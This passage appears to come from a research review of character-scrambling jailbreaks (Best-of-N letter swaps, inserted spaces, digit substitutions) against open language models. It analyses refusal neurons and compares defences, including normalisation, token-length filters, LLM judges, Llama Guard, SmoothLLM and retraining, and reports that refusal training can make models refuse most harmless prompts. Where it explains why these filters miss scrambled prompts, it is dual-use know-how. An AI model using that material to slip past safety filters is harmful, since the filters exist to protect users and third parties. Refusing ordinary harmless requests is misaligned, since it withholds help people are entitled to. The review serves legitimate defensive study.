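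| Qwen 2.5 7B | −31.5% | −26.4% | −63.0% | −56.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −48.5% | −50.7% | −64.1% | −58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −18.7% | +3.6% | −49.4% | −33.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −25.2% | −10.7% | −43.4% | −30.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the probe works better on Qwen and gradients work better on Llama. They cite −56.2% for the probe against −40.7% for gradients on Qwen 3 4B with ten neurons, and −30.2% against −43.4% on Llama 3.1 8B with 50. With 50 neurons, the probe beat the best gradient method only on Qwen 3 4B, the model in which the researchers studied refusal most closely. This comparison somewhat favors the gradient methods, because the table uses the best of three for each model. Even so, the results don't support the claim that the probe works better on Qwen models in general.

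Llama's refusals are also harder to remove without degrading its answers. Turning off 50 neurons changed 5 of Llama 3.2 3B's 12 refusals to compliance, by the same undefined measure as before. Turning off 1,000 changed all 12, but about half of the answers were degraded.

### Other behaviours

Liu and colleagues got mixed results for seven other behaviours in Qwen 3 4B, using other prompt pairs instead of letter swaps. Switching off the neurons found with true and false claims reduced the gap for disagreeing with a mistaken user by 80%. For the other six behaviours, including arithmetic, factual recall and choice of language, the top 50 neurons had no effect, so a high score alone doesn't show that a neuron matters. Adding a vector for Chinese to the residual stream did switch the language of 99.1% of 580 answers, but this technique worked in only 3 of 19 models. The smaller Qwen 3.5 2B abandoned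 correct answers on 36.7% of 30 questions when a user challenged them, and switching off 20 neurons stopped this. But switching off ten of these neurons also stopped the model from correcting false claims in a user's first message, while doubling their output raised its correction rate from 52% to 88%.

### From scrambling to keyword recognition

Liu and colleagues write that letter swaps selectively disrupt a model's recognition of keywords. Their tests show that 50 neurons carry much of the refusal signal and that swaps weaken this signal, but not that the neurons recognise words.

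A neuron's activation may instead change because the swap adds tokens, shifts later words to new positions, makes the text look odd or hides the word's meaning. *Investigating Neurons and Heads* shows a similar problem in attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. One head in Gemma 2 9B responded strongly to typos because they disrupted its normal role of recognising sentence boundaries. The study's method could not distinguish such heads from those that help correct typos.

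Liu and colleagues report two checks in their appendices. A search with safety words blanked out found 32 of the same 50 neurons, and one with topic-matched prompts found 36. They don't describe the topic-matched prompts in detail. If those prompts used normal spelling, most of the 50 neurons do not simply respond to typos. But the prompts presumably changed the request itself, so the shared neurons may respond to the harm in the whole request rather than to a keyword.

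The overlap is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Every search multiplies a given neuron's response by the same coupling, so neurons with a large coupling can reach the top 50 whatever the edit. Swapping letters in neutral words might select many of the same neurons. The appendices include neither this control nor swaps in harmless prompts.

Suppose a neuron's activation falls by 3.0 when "kill" becomes "klil" in "How do I kill a Python process?", and by 2.5 when "Python" becomes "Pyhton". Only 0.5 of the first fall is then specific to "kill". If the second fall were 0.2, the neuron would be a much better candidate for keyword recognition, provided the two swaps fragmented their words equally.

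A second control would swap letters in harmless prompts. If the same 50 neurons respond when "garden" becomes "graden" in a question about watering plants, they react to odd text even when there is nothing to refuse. A third control would split the correctly spelled safety word into unusual tokens, to separate the effect of the tokens from that of the letter order.

Related studies have used parts of this design. Li and colleagues, the same team from Palo Alto Networks, compared edits to safety words and neutral words, but measured refusals instead of individual neurons. Zhang and colleagues compared models' internal states for matched harmful and neutral words. Adding unrelated harmful words to prompts raised refusal rates by up to 49 percentage points across eight models, but this doesn't identify the neurons that recognise such words.

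Other evidence suggests that the 50 neurons come after recognition. In Li and colleagues' patching experiment on Qwen 3 4B, the two largest single-layer gains came at layers 19 and 23, before nearly all of the 50 neurons, though these estimates are rough. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 7B before and after fine-tuning and found that every weight change above their detection threshold was in attention. They infer that safety training redirects signals to neurons that already existed, which would put the neurons at the end of a route through the model. Kazemi and colleagues give an example of a refusal neuron that stayed inactive when a harmful word appeared in an innocent sentence, which suggests that the neuron responds to more than the word.

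The choice of refusal token affects which neurons the probe finds. When Liu and colleagues used an entirely different refusal token, only 30% of the top 50 neurons stayed the same. They consider this appropriate, because a different token defines a different direction to measure. But if the neurons recognised harmful keywords, the list shouldn't depend so heavily on which word opens the refusal. "I" is an especially doubtful choice, since *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points out that it isn't specific to refusals. The gap can be more stable than the list of neurons. Park and colleagues tried five versions of their word lists on 60 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, and all five predicted attack success almost equally well.

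The probe may also miss neurons, because it searches only once. Li, Zhang and colleagues searched three times, suppressing the neurons found in earlier rounds to expose backup neurons that compensate for them. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the eventual total. They also replaced activations with their average on harmless prompts instead of setting them to zero, and required each neuron to have a larger effect than a set of control neurons.

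No one appears to have published an independent replication or detailed critique of perturbation probing. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the conclusion that built-in refusals are fragile. In *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, its research group Unit 42 presents the findings as a reason to buy the company's external filters. This interest makes independent testing more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The most useful missing control would be to repeat the ranking with swaps in neutral words. This would take only 16 more forward passes, because the ranking already requires a clean run of each of the 16 prompts.

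## Defences and what they cost

Developers can repair scrambled text before the model receives it, block suspicious prompts, or change the model so that it refuses scrambled requests too. All of these defences can also affect people who make a typo or ask a harmless question about an alarming subject. Li and colleagues measure this side effect with the over-refusal rate, the share of 250 XSTest prompts that a model refuses even though they are harmless and only resemble harmful ones. To test defences, they measure the attack success rate (ASR) using Best-of-N with up to 200 tries for each of 200 HarmBench requests, and they count partly harmful answers as successes.

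### Repairing the text

Normalisation converts unusual spellings to a standard form before the tokeniser runs. A program can change capitals to lower case and turn each 3 back into an e, so that "gArd3n" becomes "garden" and the model receives the word's usual tokens. Li and colleagues tried this on altered prompts that had flipped the logit gap and recorded how often it restored refusal.

| Model | Digits in place of letters | Random capitals | Inserted spaces | Combined edits |
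|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 80% | 0% | 44% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 77% | 75% | 0% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 80% | 33% | 45% |

Llama's figures for digits and spaces and Gemma's for spaces each rest on three prompts or fewer, but the pattern is still clear. A program can easily reverse digits and capitals one character at a time, but it can't determine from the characters alone whether "gar den" should be one word or two.

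The test didn't include scrambled letters, which a fixed list of replacements can't repair. Repairing them requires a spelling corrector that compares words with a dictionary and uses context, because "graden" could be "garden" with two letters swapped or "graded" with one letter wrong. A corrector that looks only for misspelt words would miss "from" typed for "form", and it might change correct names, code or foreign words.

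No published study appears to have tested a spelling corrector against scrambled jailbreaks. GPT-4 successfully restored scrambled sentences in 2023, which suggests that a strong model could unscramble these prompts, but this would require an extra model call for every prompt.

The nearest available evidence concerns paraphrasing. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested this defence against Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that produces odd-looking strings. They had GPT-3.5 reword each prompt before passing it to one of three early open chat models.

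| Model | ASR, attack | ASR, attack and paraphrasing | ASR, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing mostly returned the models to their usual behaviour, which did little to protect Alpaca because it seldom refused anything. The paraphraser could succeed here by leaving out the strange string, but with scrambled text it would have to recover the words. Paraphrasing also made ordinary answers worse, lowering scores on a test of general helpfulness by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has already flagged.

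### Filtering by token length

A filter can look for the fragments themselves. Zychlinski and Kainan propose dividing the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens and blocking any prompt that scores below a threshold. With the toy tokeniser, "garden" has 6 characters in one token and scores 6. "Graden" splits into four tokens and scores 1.5, and "gadren" splits into five and scores 1.2. The filter adds almost no computation because the text has to go through a tokeniser anyway.

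To set the thresholds, they took about 20,000 English prompts and disguised each in five ways, including writing it backwards, shifting every letter three places along the alphabet, and encoding it in Base64. The best thresholds were between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser. With these, the filter separated disguised prompts from ordinary ones with 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy. Calling every prompt disguised would have scored 84%, because the set contained five disguised versions of each original. Accuracy was at least 99.1% for each disguise separately.

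These disguises cover the whole prompt, while a few letter swaps hardly change the average number of characters per token. In one of Zychlinski and Kainan's examples, GPT-4o's tokeniser encodes a 613-character passage as 128 tokens, an average of 4.8. Shifting the passage's letters raises the count to 294 tokens and lowers the average to 2.1. Letter swaps would have to add 82 tokens to bring the passage below GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92. If each swap added three tokens, as it does in "graden", that would take 28 altered words. Swapping letters in a tenth of the words, as Zhu and colleagues did, would lower the average by only about 5%.

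A sliding window can catch shorter edits. The filter averages characters per token over every run of, say, five tokens, so one fragmented word can bring the average below the threshold. Ordinary text can do the same. In "If I do it, I will", the five tokens from the first "I" to the second contain 11 characters, or 2.2 per token, if each word carries the space before it. Rare surnames and computer code, with its brackets and one-letter variables, are likely to cause the same problem. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate the window with one mixed text but report no false-alarm rate for it.

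The measure also fails for Chinese and Arabic, whose ordinary text has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan recognise text in these languages with a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, which splits most of the characters into several pieces. Decoding the pieces separately gives more characters than the text contains, and this excess identifies the script. They leave open how to detect disguised text in these languages.

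An older kind of filter uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Jain and colleagues' perplexity filters caught essentially all of the strings that the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack generated. They also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions when checking the whole prompt and 9% when checking it in ten-token sections. A prompt with one scrambled word has much lower perplexity than those strings, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag more ordinary prompts.

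### Asking a second model

A second language model can judge whether the first should answer a prompt. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, designed specifically against Best-of-N. The evaluator checks whether the prompt would be dangerous to answer or tries to trick the model, explains its reasoning, and ends with "yes" or "no". This is repeated several times, and the prompt is blocked if more than a third of the answers are "yes". Claude 3.5 Sonnet was run 5 times on each prompt. Llama 3 8B was less consistent and was run 25 times, although about 12 runs gave nearly the same results.

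| Prompts | Number | Blocked, Claude | Blocked, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks published by Hughes and colleagues | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| New altered prompts that jailbroke Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| New altered prompts that failed to | 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Random altered prompts | 1,590 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Harmful prompts with normal spelling | 159 | 100% | 98.7% |
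| Ordinary prompts | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

Llama 3 8B, when used to judge prompts instead of answering them, blocked 998 of 1,000 that had jailbroken it. This suggests that the model can often recognise the harm in a scrambled request when its task is to judge, which is consistent with the evidence that reasoning before answering helps.

Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the check makes Best-of-N about 500 times harder. If that held for every request, 10,000 tries against a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet would achieve about as much as 20 tries against an unprotected one. Twenty tries would still give an ASR of roughly 25% under the power law fitted earlier. But three of the seven prompts that the Claude evaluator let through were versions of the same three-word request, so many other requests may be much harder to break than average. An attacker could also choose edits that mislead the evaluator,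 but Armstrong and colleagues didn't test this.

The low false-alarm rate comes from 250 prompts with normal spelling. Even with no false alarms in that sample, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. More importantly, the evaluator is instructed to block attempts at trickery, and a scrambled prompt may look like one even when the request is harmless. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the alterations made harmful prompts more suspicious. The check might therefore block a question about watering a "gAdren" as readily as a dangerous request, and finding out would require testing scrambled harmless prompts.

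Armstrong and colleagues also tried judging the answers instead of the prompts. The Llama evaluator blocked only 760 of 1,000 answers that an automatic grader had counted as harmful. But it caught the answers to all three jailbreaks that one of the prompt evaluators had missed, so the two checks may work well together.

Another defence, which needs less compute, is a model trained only to classify text. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters and labels text as safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues placed it in front of two models and returned a standard refusal whenever it flagged a prompt. The attack success rate fell from 37% to 10% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 35% to 7% on Mistral 7B. Over-refusal rose by 0.8 percentage points for each model, or two more refusals among 250 harmless prompts.

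The fall in ASR is too large to be an effect of the choice of judge. When three judge models rated 50 answers from Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Guard and 50 without it, they put the ASR at 8% to 16% with the filter and 34% to 48% without it. The filter flagged about 95% of the attack prompts, but Best-of-N sends many variants of each request. With 200 variants, an average of ten would pass the filter.

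Li and colleagues also tested Self-Reminder, which adds an instruction to answer responsibly. It lowered Llama's attack success rate to 11%, about as far as Llama Guard did, but raised over-refusal from 7.2% to 25.6%. Self-Reminder avoids the need for a second model such as Llama Guard, which roughly doubles the memory that an 8-billion-parameter chatbot requires. Zychlinski and Kainan note that character edits can also mislead guard models, which are language models too.

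### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and has the model answer every copy, which is roughly what a Best-of-N attacker does. A judge then decides which answers are harmful, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict. One of its three kinds of edit is called "swap", but it replaces characters with random ones rather than transposing them.

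Robey and colleagues designed this for strings like those from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which stop working if a few characters change. Suppose that each altered copy has a chance α of getting a safe answer. With N copies, and ties counting as safe, the chance of a safe result is:

sum over t from N/2 to N of C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)^(N − t)

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies, and N is even. Voting makes the more common outcome even more likely. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the result is safe 99.4% of the time, but with α = 0.3 it is safe only 15% of the time, half as often as with a single copy.

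For an optimised string, α is high. Using more than six copies reduced the attack success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. The defence is less certain to work against a Best-of-N prompt. New random edits can't put the prompt's letters back in order, but they create another random version of the request, and models refuse most of those. If a model answers most scrambled versions of a request, the vote helps the attacker.

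SmoothLLM multiplies the number of model calls by N, the number of altered copies it makes of each prompt, and the added typos make ordinary answers worse. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%.

Li and colleagues tested the defence, with ten copies and 10% of the characters changed, against Best-of-N. They ran it only on requests that a model had refused in their unaltered form, and they report two attack success rates. The first is the share of those requests on which the attack succeeded. The second is a share of all 200 requests, and it counts each request the model had not refused as a failure of the defence.

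| Model | Refused unaltered | ASR, no defence | SmoothLLM, refused requests only | SmoothLLM, all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 180 | 37.0% | 5.6% | 15.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 104 | 35.0% | 20.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 168 | 8.0% | 5.4% | 20.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 179 | 8.5% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 143 | 14.0% | 16.8% | 40.5% |

On Mistral, 21 of the 104 refused requests got through (20.2%). Adding the other 96 gives 117 of 200 (58.5%). SmoothLLM therefore looks either much better or much worse than no defence, depending on which rate is used.

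Neither denominator gives a fair comparison with the undefended models. The smaller one leaves out the requests on which the attack worked most easily, while the undefended ASR covers all 200. With the larger one, every unrefused answer counts as harmful. But when the undefended Mistral was attacked, Gemini classified its answers to only 70 of the 200 requests as harmful, so many of the 96 unrefused answers were probably not harmful by that standard. A better test would run the defence on all 200 requests and judge the answers that users would receive. By either count, SmoothLLM does better than no defence on Llama and worse on Gemma, so the results so far support using it only on Llama.

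The choice of which requests to count also reverses the comparison with preference training. When all 200 requests are counted, the best preference-trained versions have a lower ASR than SmoothLLM on four of the five models. When only refused requests are counted, Li and colleagues say that SmoothLLM does better on three models, but in their detailed figures it has the lower ASR on all five, by only one or two percentage points on Gemma and Qwen 2.5.

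SmoothLLM lowered over-refusal on four of the models, for instance from 11.2% to 7.2% on Mistral, but raised it from 7.2% to 9.6% on Llama. A harmless prompt that a model refuses in its original form may get an answer when most of its altered copies don't trigger a refusal.

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence similar to SmoothLLM, but with learned edits instead of random ones. An automatic search finds a rule for inserting characters at selected positions in every prompt. Reš, Kaška and colleagues tested the defence on 33 open models with 22 kinds of jailbreak and found that it substantially reduced successful attacks, but some severe failures remained. They didn't consider attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it, and they recommend it only as one layer among several.

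### Retraining on fragmented prompts

If models fail to refuse scrambled requests because safety training contains none, adding some should help. Li and colleagues tested this with 55 checkpoints, each a version of a model saved after a different training run. They used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed by keeping the original weights fixed and training small added matrices. They took the harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and AdvBench so that HarmBench remained unseen. In the altered-data runs, they rewrote half of the harmful prompts with scrambled letters, inserted spaces, digits and other edits.

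Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate refusals of these prompts. Preference training used DPO to make each model favour a refusal over a harmful answer it had given to an altered prompt. The table shows the runs at the largest common setting, in which half of the training examples were ordinary helpful ones.

| Model | ASR before | ASR, preference | ASR, supervised | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal, preference | Over-refusal, supervised |
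|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 35.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.0% | 18.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 66.8% |

(The paper's main results include the preference run for Gemma, although an appendix says there was none at this setting.)

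Preference training hardly affected over-refusal, but it didn't reliably lower the ASR either. Mistral's fall from 35% to 28% looked promising, so Li and colleagues repeated the training four times with fewer examples and different random seeds. The ASRs were 20%, 22%, 25% and 37%. Their average of 26% is below the original 35%, but a developer who trained once could get a slightly worse model. There was no clear improvement in six further runs on Llama, which gave 35% to 42%, or in three on Qwen 2.5, which gave 9% to 16.5%. For Qwen 3 and Gemma, the researchers had too few training pairs to draw a conclusion.

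Supervised training sharply lowered the ASR on two of the five model families, Llama and Gemma, but both models then refused two-thirds of the harmless prompts. Li and colleagues claim success on a third, Mistral, but the figures don't support this. Its ASR fell by 4.5 points, or nine requests out of 200. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 5. Over-refusal on Mistral nearly tripled for little or no reduction in ASR. Preference training lowered Mistral's ASR further, with no increase in over-refusal.

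A second test, which measures the logit gap instead of harmful answers, helps explain the claim about Mistral. Before and after training, Li and colleagues ran their program, which inserts spaces to turn a positive gap negative, on 50 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones from XSTest. If training repairs only the link between harmful requests and refusal, the program should succeed less often on harmful prompts and about as often as before on harmless ones. If success falls on both, the model has become more inclined to refuse in general. The table shows the share of prompts with a positive gap that the program flipped, before and after supervised training.

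| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 10% | 68% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 22% | 96% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% | 36% | 77% | 44% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 79% | 55% | 64% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 6% | 100% | 13% |

On four models, refusal became harder to overcome for both harmful and harmless prompts. Repeating the test with digits in place of letters gave the same result on Mistral and Gemma. Only Qwen 3 shows the pattern of a selective repair, and its attack success rate fell by just one percentage point.

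The test counts only prompts that start with a positive gap, and a model that has learned to refuse more has more such prompts. Mistral's percentages for harmless prompts are consistent with 21 of 22 before training and 2 of 50 afterwards. The before and after figures may therefore come from different prompts, and the paper's confidence intervals are too narrow because they are based on 50 prompts each time. The over-refusal rates also support the general conclusion, so it is probably right. Li and colleagues present the test as a candidate that other teams still need to validate.

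The over-refusal seems to come from refusal training in general rather than from the fragmented prompts. When Li and colleagues trained Llama in the same way on harmful prompts with normal spelling, it refused 67.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with 66.8% after training on fragmented ones. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 31.6% and 32.4%. Jain and colleagues saw an extreme case in 2023, when a model fine-tuned only on refusals soon refused everything.

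The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well a better method of training on fragments could work. An obvious addition would be scrambled harmless prompts with helpful answers, so that the model stops treating odd spelling as a reason to refuse. Larger changes to the weights might also help, since Li and colleagues tried only one size of LoRA matrix.

### Changing the tokens

BPE-dropout, which skips merges at random, can serve as a defence because it breaks up the tokens that some attacks depend on. *SafeDecoding* (2024) includes it as a comparison method, with 20% of merges skipped. Jain and colleagues tested its effect on safety, and the table shows their results with 40% of merges skipped.

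| Model | Attack, normal tokens | Attack, dropout | No attack, normal tokens | No attack, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco 7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon 7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Dropout weakened the optimised strings on two models, but their attack success rate stayed high. General helpfulness scores fell from 54 to 48 for Vicuna and from 53 to 49 for Guanaco. Dropout also nearly doubled Vicuna's rate of harmful answers to plain requests. Random splitting can damage refusal in the same way as the unusual tokenisations that Geh and colleagues studied. Dropout also can't help with a transposition, because skipping merges in "graden" only breaks the word up further.

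Jain and colleagues suggest using dropout during fine-tuning instead, so that a model learns to refuse the same request under many tokenisations. They didn't try this. It would address unfamiliar tokens more directly, but it still wouldn't teach the model to recognise a word whose letters are in the wrong order.

Byte-level models do not use whole-word tokens, so a letter swap cannot break one up. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compares models with 7 billion parameters on programming problems. When the prompts were altered, the share of problems solved fell from 32.9% to 14.9% for the model with an ordinary tokeniser, and from 26.2% to 18.7% for the byte-level model. Most of the byte-level model's advantage on altered prompts came from changes to spaces and indentation, so the result is weak evidence about letter swaps.

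*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) tests edits closer to scrambling. Its model combines the bytes of each word into a single vector and processes the text word by word, which avoids most of the extra length of byte-level input. When the researchers reordered, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word, this model lost less accuracy on multiple-choice questions than a comparable model with an ordinary tokeniser. When they wrote the prompts entirely in capitals, the ordinary model lost three times as much accuracy as the hierarchical one.

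Both approaches require training a new model. An existing model can produce byte-level probabilities with extra computation, but when Altıntaş and colleagues tried this on 40 examples, it took several hours instead of the usual few minutes.

None of these three studies measured refusal. A model that reads scrambled words better might refuse more scrambled requests because it recognises their meaning, but it might also give more useful answers to those it fails to refuse. If its safety training contained only normal spelling, it could still have learned to refuse only the normal byte sequences.
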